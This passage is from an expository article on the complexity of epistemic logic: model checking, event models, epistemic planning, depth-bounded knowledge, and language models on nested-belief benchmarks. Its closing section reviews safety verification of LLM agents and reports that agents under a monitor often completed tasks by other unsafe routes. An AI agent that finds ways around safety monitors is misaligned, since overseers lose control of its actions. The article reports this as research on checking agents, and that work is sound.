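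Checking such a formula on a listed model takes polynomial time. For [ψ!]φ, the program marks the worlds where ψ holds, copies them and the links between them into a new model, and then marks φ there. The new model does not depend on the starting world, so the program marks each part of the formula in only one model, and no model is larger than the original. The total time is still at most proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the original model. According to Aucher and Schwarzentruber, the problem stays in P if the formula also contains common-knowledge operators. With 20 children, the original model has over a million worlds, so a checker would use a compact description instead of listing them.

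The formula [ψ!]K_a φ is equivalent to ψ → K_a [ψ!]φ, and a few similar rules can remove the announcements from any formula. The depths of the announced statements then add to the depth of the claim. For example, "After the three announcements, a knows that a is muddy" becomes a formula of depth 3 about the original eight worlds. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, so it is better to delete the worlds where the announced statement is false than to rewrite the formula.

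### Private events

If a whispers something to b, nobody can delete worlds for everyone, because c has not learned anything. An event model describes what each agent notices. It looks like a Kripke model with events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition, which is a formula that must be true for the event to happen, and each agent has links between the events that they can't tell apart. The product update combines this with the current model:

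- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which the precondition of event e holds at world w.
- An agent can't tell (w, e) from (v, f) if they can't tell w from v and can't tell e from f.
- The basic facts are the same at (w, e) as at w, except for any that e changes.

A public announcement is an event model with a single event.

Suppose that c leaves the card game, and a may or may not show their card to b while c is away. There are four possible events: a shows card 1, 2 or 3, each with the precondition that a holds that card, or nothing happens, which has no precondition. Players a and b can tell the four events apart, and c can't. Six deals and four events make 24 pairs, but only 12 satisfy the preconditions, because a can show only the card they hold. If the deal is 123 and a showed the card, b now knows the deal. Player c considers four worlds possible, the deals 123 and 213 with and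 without the showing, so c doesn't know whether b knows the deal.

The links between events may run in only one direction. In an example that Aucher and Schwarzentruber take from the battle of Waterloo, Marshal Blücher receives a message that the Duke of Wellington wants to attack at dawn, while Wellington thinks that nothing is happening. In the new model Wellington wrongly believes that Blücher doesn't know, so the operators here are better read as belief than as knowledge.

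The number of worlds in a model can grow exponentially with the number of event models applied to it. De Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe a case in which Ayla flips a coin and looks at it, while Blair sees her look but doesn't see the result. The event model has two events, heads and tails. If Ayla does this with 20 different coins, the 20 event models contain only 40 events in total, but a model that began with one world ends up with 2^20, or 1,048,576. In general, applying k event models with m events each can multiply the number of worlds by m^k.

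### Checking without building the model

The labelling algorithm would need exponential time and memory to mark all these worlds. Aucher and Schwarzentruber's algorithm avoids building the final model by writing each of its worlds as a starting world followed by a list of events. With 20 coins, each world takes only 21 entries.

To check K_a φ at such a world, the program goes through every list formed by replacing the starting world, and each event, with one that a can't distinguish from it. For each list, it checks that every event's precondition holds at the starting world after the earlier events have happened. If the list passes, it checks φ there. Each of these checks involves a shorter formula or fewer events, so the program only has to store a limited number of unfinished checks at a time. It therefore needs only polynomial memory.

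As with compact descriptions, saving memory makes checking slower. Blair can't tell any of the 2^20 outcomes apart, so checking "Blair knows that Ayla knows that Blair knows …" can require going through 2^40 combinations, about a trillion.

Aucher and Schwarzentruber also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete. They translate quantified Boolean formulas, as in the hardness proofs for satisfiability and for compact descriptions, but here events encode the quantifiers. The variable p_i counts as true if a chain of exactly i links leads from the actual world to a world without outgoing links. One event adds such a chain, and another changes nothing. "For every value of p_i" becomes "whichever of these two events happens", and "there is a value of p_i" becomes "one of these two events can happen so that". The proof uses only one agent, and all the preconditions are trivially true.

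### Which limits help?

This proof uses links that are not equivalence relations, and formulas that offer a choice between events. Aucher and Schwarzentruber left open whether the problem is as hard when all links are equivalence relations and formulas offer no such choice. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, proved that it is if the number of agents is unlimited. De Haan and van de Pol then determined how hard it is with few agents. All the links in the table are equivalence relations.

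| Agents | Formula offers a choice of events | Events change facts | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | in P |
| 1 | no | yes | Δ₂ᵖ-hard, in PSPACE |
| 1 | yes | yes or no | PSPACE-complete |
| 2 or more | yes or no | yes or no | PSPACE-complete |

The first case, with a single agent and events that change no facts, is easy because the model can't grow. The agent considers a set of worlds possible, and we can merge any two with the same facts. An event that changes no facts can only delete worlds from this set. If the agent can't tell two events apart, a world survives if it satisfies the precondition of either. Once events can change facts, n events can produce all 2^n combinations of n facts, and later events can be used to test whether any combination satisfies a given formula.

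Checking is PSPACE-hard with two agents, even when the events are very simple. De Haan and van de Pol prove this using only three basic facts and events in which some agents learn which of two statements is true while the others see them learn it, as when Blair watches Ayla look at a coin. In their proof, the two agents' links alternate to form chains, and the length of each chain identifies the variable it represents.

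Limiting the depth of the formula doesn't make checking much easier. Van de Pol and colleagues studied theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. In their model, an observer sees a series of actions and has to decide whether a claim about someone's beliefs is now true. They show that this problem is NP-hard even when the claim has depth 1, so the difficulty doesn't depend on nesting such as "I think that you think that I think", which many cognitive scientists suspect is the cause. Given a propositional formula with n variables, n events create a world for every combination of truth values. Further events then check the clauses one at a time and record the result in a single fact. The claim to be checked can be short and shallow because it is only that an agent considers it possible that this fact is true.

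The only combination of limits they found to work is keeping both the number of events per event model, e, and the number of updates, u, small. The time is then at most e^u times a polynomial in the size of the input, because a program can build the final model. They note that in Thomas Bolander's models of false-belief tests, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand that others can be mistaken, no action has more than four events, so three actions enlarge the model at most 64 times. Limiting only one of the two numbers is not enough. If u is small but e is not, the exponent of the polynomial probably has to grow with u, even if the number of agents, the preconditions and the formula are all small.

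### Searching for a sequence of events

So far the sequence of events was given. In epistemic planning, the task is to find one. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020) describe this in *DEL-based epistemic planning* as working out how to get from one's current state of knowledge to a desired one. The input is a starting model, a goal formula and a finite list of available actions, each described by an event model. A plan may use each action any number of times.

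*Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, by Aucher and Bolander, gives an example in which neither of two agents knows whether p is true. The goal is for both to know p without either knowing that the other knows it. Telling one agent privately and then the other achieves this, but a public announcement would not, because it would make p common knowledge.

Checking a proposed plan always finishes, so a program can find a plan, if one exists, by trying all plans of length 1, then all plans of length 2, and so on. If none exists, the search may never stop, because the models can keep growing and there is in general no length after which the program can give up. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, first proved that with several agents, no program can always decide whether a plan exists. They encoded Turing machines as planning problems with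 three agents, in which actions change facts the way a machine writes symbols on its tape. For a single agent whose links form an equivalence relation, they showed the problem is decidable.

Aucher and Bolander proved in 2013 that whether a plan can reach a given goal is undecidable for two agents, even if actions change only what agents know. Their proof uses machines with two counters, whose instructions add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or test whether it is zero. No program can decide whether an arbitrary machine of this kind halts. In the simplest version of the proof, a chain of n + 1 worlds represents the number n, and an action lengthens or shortens the chain by one world. Carrying out a plan then amounts to running the machine, and the goal is true when the machine reaches its halt instruction.

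Aucher and Bolander point out that this makes model checking on a given finite model undecidable too if formulas may contain an operator for "after repeating these events any number of times". With that operator, a formula can express that a plan exists.

Later work looked for the simplest actions that make planning undecidable, measured by the modal depth of their preconditions. Planning is decidable if the preconditions contain no knowledge operators and any changes of fact don't depend on knowledge either. By 2018 researchers had shown that it is undecidable with preconditions of depth 2 and no changes of fact, and with preconditions of depth 1 if actions may change facts. The case of depth 1 without changes of fact remained open until April 2026, when *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos) proved it undecidable for two or more agents, whatever one assumes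 about their links.

His proof uses Post's correspondence problem. Each block has one string of 0s and 1s on the top and another on the bottom, and the problem is to decide whether blocks from a given set can be lined up, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows read the same. For example, if block A has 0 on top and 01 below, and block B has 11 on top and 1 below, then A followed by B gives 011 in both rows. No program can solve this problem for every set of blocks.

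In the planning problem, the model has two branches of worlds, one for each row. Each action in the first stage adds a block by extending both branches. One action then ends this stage. Each later action removes the last symbol from both branches, provided the two symbols are equal. The goal is to empty both branches. For A and B, the plan has six actions: two to add the blocks, one to change stage and three to remove the symbols 1, 1 and 0. Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because they only need to test for the end of a branch, which requires checking just one link ahead.

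Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of how hard planning is, since other restrictions make the problem decidable. One limits the length of the plan. Another requires that no two events in an action have preconditions that can be true together, so each world has at most one successor and the model can't grow. Proofs like the one with the blocks depend on such growth.

The complexity of planning also depends on the shape of the event models. For actions that change no facts and have no knowledge operators in their preconditions, Bolander lists planning in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* as NP-complete if every action is a public announcement, PSPACE-complete if the links between an action's events form a tree, and in EXPSPACE if the links can form any pattern.

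With one agent, the difficulty of planning depends on the axiom that agents know what they don't know, which also separates NP from PSPACE for satisfiability. Planning can be undecidable without this axiom. If the axiom holds and actions don't change facts, planning is NP-complete. Actions can then only delete worlds, as in the first row of the table above, so if there is a plan, there is one with no more steps than the starting model has worlds.

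## Do the verdicts hold for agents that can reason only to a limited depth?

So far, we have counted only the computation done by the model checker and ignored the agents' own reasoning. K_a φ is true if φ holds at every world that agent a cannot rule out. Anything that follows from what a knows also holds at all of those worlds, so a knows it too, however long it would take to work out. Agents therefore know every consequence of what they know and every logical truth, which logicians call logical omniscience. For example, an agent who sees the product of two 300-digit primes also knows the two primes, because that number has the same factors at every world.

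Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, name three fields where limits on agents' reasoning matter. Security analysts have to reason about eavesdroppers who cannot factor large numbers. In game theory, players may be unable to compute the equilibrium they are supposed to play. In distributed computing, acting optimally can require knowledge that agents cannot compute in polynomial time unless P = NP.

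### Weaker definitions of knowledge

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to weaken the definition.

| Approach | Agent a knows φ if | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | φ is on a list of the formulas a knows | the modeller already knows exactly what a knows |
| Awareness | φ holds at every world a considers possible, and a is aware of φ | a lacks a concept, or the details of a's reasoning don't matter |
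| Algorithmic knowledge | a's algorithm answers "yes" to φ | a follows a known procedure |
| Impossible worlds | φ holds at every world a considers possible, and some of these may be contradictory | a has a mistaken picture of the situation |

The standard description of an eavesdropper, published by Dolev and Yao in 1983, fits algorithmic knowledge. The eavesdropper can split a message into its parts and decrypt a message if it has the key, but it cannot break encryption in any other way. Its algorithm applies these rules to intercepted messages and answers "yes" if it can derive the content in question. An analyst who has no idea which methods the eavesdropper uses can work with awareness instead, and include some worlds where the eavesdropper has decrypted the message and others where it hasn't.

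Impossible worlds are useful for modelling an agent who doesn't know whether a number n is prime. In an ordinary model every agent knows this, since n is prime at every world or at none. Impossible worlds let the modeller include both cases. For k such numbers there are 2^k combinations of prime and not prime, only one of which is possible, and the modeller can delete impossible ones as the agent does the calculations.

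For any finite list of formulas, each of the four approaches has a model in which the agent knows exactly the formulas on the list. So "a knows p and q" need not even imply "a knows p". If the agent has to consider at least one genuinely possible world, a few constraints return, including that what it knows must be consistent. The approaches differ once agents assign probabilities. An agent with limited awareness still gives equivalent statements the same probability, but an agent that considers impossible worlds need not.

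Checking a formula under these definitions is not much harder, apart from the time that a's own algorithm takes. But somebody has to supply the list, the awareness sets, the algorithm or the impossible worlds, and the reliability of the verdict depends on how accurately these describe the agent.

### The information an agent has

The usual defence of the standard definition is that K_a describes the information agent a has, not what a has worked out from it. A logic can include both notions. Halpern and Pucella note that the 1988 paper that introduced awareness reserved K for the standard kind of knowledge and used a separate symbol, X, for explicit knowledge.

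On this reading, whatever a limited agent knows explicitly it also knows in the standard sense, provided it never takes itself to know something that its information leaves open. So if a standard check shows that the agent does not know something, the agent does not know it explicitly either, but a result that it does know something may not carry over.

| Claim | Result of the standard check | For a limited agent |
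|---|---|---|
| a never knows the secret | holds | still holds |
| a never knows the secret | fails | may hold |
| whenever q, a knows p | holds | may fail |
| whenever q, a knows p | fails | still fails |

The same argument works at any depth for Cohen and Lomuscio's two kinds of specification. Negative specifications that hold will still hold for limited agents, and positive ones that fail will still fail. Verifying a negative specification usually takes more computation when agents have perfect recall, but the result is more robust. Claims that mix the two kinds, such as "a knows that b does not know p", can become false because a may be unable to work out that b is ignorant. They can also become true, because b may be ignorant only through poor reasoning, and a may know this.

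If the standard check confirms that a diner in the dining cryptographers protocol doesn't know who paid, no amount of computing power will help that diner identify the payer. With encryption, the check can raise a false alarm. Often only one key turns an intercepted text into a meaningful message, so the text determines the message, and the check reports that the eavesdropper knows it even if finding the key would take a billion years.

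### A depth for every agent

Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded epistemic logic*, limit only one kind of reasoning, the nesting of knowledge. Their models give each agent a depth at each world, which is a whole number from 0 upwards. K_a φ is true at a world w if two conditions hold:

1. φ is true at every world that a cannot tell from w.
2. Agent a's depth at w is at least the modal depth of φ.

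A second operator, K_a^∞, drops the second condition, so it expresses what a would know with unlimited depth. The language also has the basic statements P_a^d, meaning that a has depth at least d, and E_a^d, meaning that a has depth exactly d. For example, K_a (P_b^5 → K_b p) means "a knows that if b has depth at least 5, b knows p". An agent's depth can differ from world to world, so agents may be unsure of each other's depth and even of their own.

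In the card game at the deal 123, an agent a of depth 0 knows that b holds card 2 or card 3, because the formula for this fact contains no knowledge operator. Agent a needs depth 1 to know that b doesn't know a's card. It also needs depth 1 to know that it knows its own card, so the rules that reduce any formula about one agent to depth 1 no longer apply.

Limiting depth removes only part of the idealisation. Agents still know every consequence of what they know that is shallow enough, so an agent of depth 0 can still factor any number. Depth also depends on how a formula is written. The statement "p" is true at the same worlds as "p, and b either knows p or doesn't", but an agent of depth 0 can know only "p".

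Depth limits add little time to checking a formula. After the usual pass for K_a φ, the labelling algorithm removes the mark from the worlds where a's depth is too small. Arthaud and Rinard show that model checking remains P-complete and satisfiability for two or more agents PSPACE-complete. To test satisfiability, a program rewrites K_a φ as "a has depth at least d, and K_a^∞ φ", where d is the depth of φ. It then searches branch by branch, as it does for ordinary knowledge, and checks that the claims about depth at each world are compatible.

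Limiting the agents' reasoning depth does not make satisfiability easier, even though limiting the depth of formulas does. The formula can still be as deep as one likes, and the model that satisfies it can give the agents any depth.

### The muddy children with limited depth

Taking in an announcement uses up some of an agent's reasoning depth. When the usual rules remove an announcement from a formula, the depth of the announced statement adds to the depth of what the agent has to know. Arthaud and Rinard therefore subtract the statement's depth from the depth of every agent who takes it in. An agent of depth 5 who takes in a statement of depth 2 has depth 3 left.

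An agent whose depth is too small doesn't learn that the announcement has taken place. The update keeps a copy of the old model, in which nobody has announced anything, next to the new model, which lacks the deleted worlds. Only agents with enough depth can tell the two apart.

In their version of the muddy children puzzle, the children speak in turn. All three are muddy, so the actual world is 111. The table shows what happens if the children can reason to unlimited depth.

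| Statement | Worlds it deletes |
|---|---|
| The father says that at least one child is muddy | 000 |
| c does not know that c is muddy | 001 |
| b does not know that b is muddy | 010, 011 |

Child a is muddy at all four remaining worlds, so a now knows that it is muddy. The father's statement has depth 0 and uses none of a's reasoning depth. Each child's statement has depth 1, so a needs a depth of 2 to process both.

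Suppose child a has depth 1. Taking in c's statement uses up that depth, so a misses b's statement. For all a knows, b hasn't spoken and 011 is still possible, so a doesn't find out.

Now suppose a has plenty of depth but b has none. At 011, b sees that a is clean and c is muddy, and needs c's statement to work out the answer. If b misses that statement, b doesn't know the answer there either. Then b's "I don't know" no longer rules out 011, so a can't work out the answer, however deeply a can reason.

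Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, a child can solve the puzzle only if it has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows this. With 20 muddy children, that means a depth of at least 19. These conditions are sufficient if the child also knows that a second muddy child knows its own depth is at least k − 2, that the second knows that a third knows its own depth is at least k − 3, and so on. For example, if three children a, b and c are muddy and everyone knows the depths, a can solve the puzzle when a has depth 2, b has depth 1 and c has depth 0.

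### Announcements make checking harder

An ordinary public announcement can only shrink a model, but when agents reason to a limited depth, each announcement can double the number of worlds, because the update keeps the old worlds alongside the updated ones. Arthaud and Rinard show that model checking in this setting is NP-hard and takes at most exponential time.

The hardness proof uses announcements that contain no information. Each is a logical truth nested inside many knowledge operators for one very deep agent, and it only uses up depth. For example, suppose a model starts with a single world and two agents, x with depth 3 and y with depth 4. After an announcement of depth 4 and then one of depth 3, the model has four worlds, which differ in the announcements that have taken place.

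| Announcements that took place | x's depth | y's depth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 |
| only the one of depth 4 | 3 | 0 |
| only the one of depth 3 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

If a depth of 0 stands for "false" and any other depth for "true", the four worlds cover every combination of two truth values. An observer of depth 0 misses both announcements and considers all four worlds possible. Asking whether this observer considers a certain combination possible then amounts to asking whether a formula of ordinary logic is satisfiable. With n agents and n announcements, there are 2^n combinations.

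Two simpler update rules keep model checking in P, but each has an odd consequence. Under one, every announcement uses up some of every agent's reasoning depth, even if the agent is too shallow to process it. In the example with depths 2, 1 and 0, child c ends up knowing nothing, not even logical truths. The other rule makes no second copy of the model, and only agents who are deep enough update their links. A shallow agent can then learn what a deeper one concluded from a statement that the shallow agent was too shallow to process.

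### Nested belief in language models

Language models also have limits, which researchers measure with stories about who believes what. In a typical story, John puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Mary moves it to the table. Mary thinks John thinks it is still in the drawer. Each sentence corresponds to an event model, so a program can apply the product update after each one and check any nested belief.

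In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used such a program to produce training labels. They generated 20,000 examples with a script and had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, reason through them step by step. The logic program computed the correct beliefs after each event to show which steps were right. They used these labels to train another model to score single steps of reasoning. To answer a new question, a small model makes up to 1,024 attempts, and the scores determine which answer it gives.

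For Llama3.2-3B, average accuracy rose from 47.4 to 81.0 per cent, and from 36.8 to 75.0 per cent on questions with four nested beliefs. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 75.1 to 84.5 per cent. A plain majority vote among the attempts didn't help. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues tried four ways of combining the step scores and reported the best one for each question. The test stories also came from the same kind of script as the training stories.

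In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 400 questions from the same family, 80 for each number of nested beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Plain" means the model reasoned step by step in its own words, and "views" means it used the method Lei and colleagues propose.

| Nested beliefs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
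| GPT-5.4, plain | 100 | 88.75 | 60 | 68.75 | 71.25 |
| GPT-5.4, views | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, plain | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 83.75 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, views | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B, plain | 100 | 93.75 | 65 | 62.5 | 58.75 |
| Gemma-4-26B, views | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |

In the "views" method, the language model first turns the story into a list of facts that hold after each event. To answer "Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is?", it works out Mary's view of this list, in which events she missed leave her earlier beliefs unchanged. It then works out John's view from Mary's. Each nested belief adds one view, much as each nested operator adds one pass to the labelling algorithm. GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens (pieces of text) per question with this method, compared with 600 for plain reasoning.

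Much of the drop in accuracy disappears once the language model writes down the intermediate results. The remaining errors are mostly errors of reading. On a set of dialogues, GPT-5.4 with the new method got 97.5 per cent right and Gemma-4 got 86.1 per cent. A typical mistake was to assume that a character who walked in at the end of a conversation had heard all of it. Working out what each character observed is part of building the epistemic model.

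### Acting on what others know

Answering questions about a story doesn't require using the answers. In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), language models control a team of agents, usually three, in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. Each task has physical goals, such as putting a bowl on a certain table, and knowledge goals, such as "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table". Of the 300 tasks, 112 have knowledge goals of depth 1, 79 of depth 2 and 109 of depth 3.

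To show that a task has a solution, Juneja and colleagues describe how to turn each knowledge goal into an ordinary fact that an "observe" or "inform" action can make true, so that a standard planning program can look for a solution. This is the syntactic approach, so agents don't automatically know the consequences of what they know. When agent 1 tells agent 0 where the bowl is, agent 0 needs a second message to count as knowing that agent 1 knows. In a Kripke model with truthful messages, one message would be enough.

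A run succeeds if the team achieves all the physical goals. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what the others know. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models solved any task in all three attempts. Single attempts succeeded between 3.3 and 8.3 per cent of the time, while the models' answers about knowledge were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Gemini-Pro had the largest gap: its answers were right 63.3 per cent of the time, but its attempts succeeded only 6.7 per cent of the time.

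The way the tasks were selected explains part of this gap. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked from examples, 90 per cent of which a group of models had failed. That group included two of the seven models tested, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2. The program kept a new task only if a model failed it when some information was private and solved it when everyone had all the information. The selection did not use the answers about knowledge. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Flash did better at acting (42.5 per cent) than at answering (27.5 per cent). The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 40 tasks in each half, with three attempts at each.

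Depth doesn't seem to explain why the tasks were difficult. Juneja and colleagues found that the models were unreliable at every depth, and that difficulty did not simply increase with nesting. They examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor coordination about who knew what. In one, only agent 0 knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged in, but it spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. By then agent 1 had guessed, agent 2 had put the frame in the wrong cabinet, and the team had almost no messages left. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may no longer be typical.

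### Checking the agents themselves

All of these tests use logic to check the answers or the tasks. Checking in advance what a language-model agent will do is much harder. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies that specify, verify or enforce the safety of such agents' plans. Model checking is the most common algorithm in these studies, but they found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. They define safety properties in temporal logic, without knowledge operators.

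Dantas and colleagues identify writing the specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. A checker that receives a wrong translation can approve an unsafe plan. Monitoring agents while they act is the most mature approach, but it covers only single steps or short stretches. In one study, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, since each rests on one or two studies.

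Epistemic model checking needs a fixed set of states, given as a list or by a compact description, and language-model agents don't easily meet this requirement. An agent that writes free text has no natural list of possible actions, and its choices are partly random. Grouping the actions into a few types makes the model finite, but the verdict then applies only to the grouped model.

To use the method, we also need to know what each agent observes. A log can record every text the agent receives, and an agent that receives the same texts in two runs can't tell them apart. But the log doesn't show what the agent picked up in training, and nobody has a list of that. If a secret appeared in the training data, a check based on the log may wrongly report that the agent doesn't know it. The surrounding software may also shorten or summarise earlier messages, in which case the agent has neither perfect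 recall nor a memory of fixed content.

One response is to let a separate program keep track of what agents know. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a language model suggests an action and a "guard" permits it only if a stated condition holds in an exact record of the situation. The agent's own reasoning ability then doesn't matter, because the guard works from the information the agent has.

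Nasiri and colleagues model agents who each start with one secret and share all the secrets they know whenever two of them call each other. Suppose a guard lets agent a call agent b only if a does not yet know b's secret. The guard allows the first call and refuses a second. Each agent gives a positive probability to every history of calls that it can't rule out, and knowing something means giving it probability 1. The paper proves that changing these probabilities never changes whether the guard allows a call, as long as they stay positive.

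The number of calls is unlimited, so the model is infinite and the labelling algorithm doesn't apply directly. There is a proof that the guard's question is decidable for conditions of depth 1, such as "a knows that b knows c's secret", where knowing a secret counts as a basic fact. The proof doesn't cover conditions that nest one knowledge operator inside another. The work includes no reported tests of a working system, and its theorems apply to a real one only if it matches the model. Calls are also the only actions whose effects are defined. Adding free-form messages would first require deciding what the messages can express, who sees them, and what happens when one is ambiguous or false.
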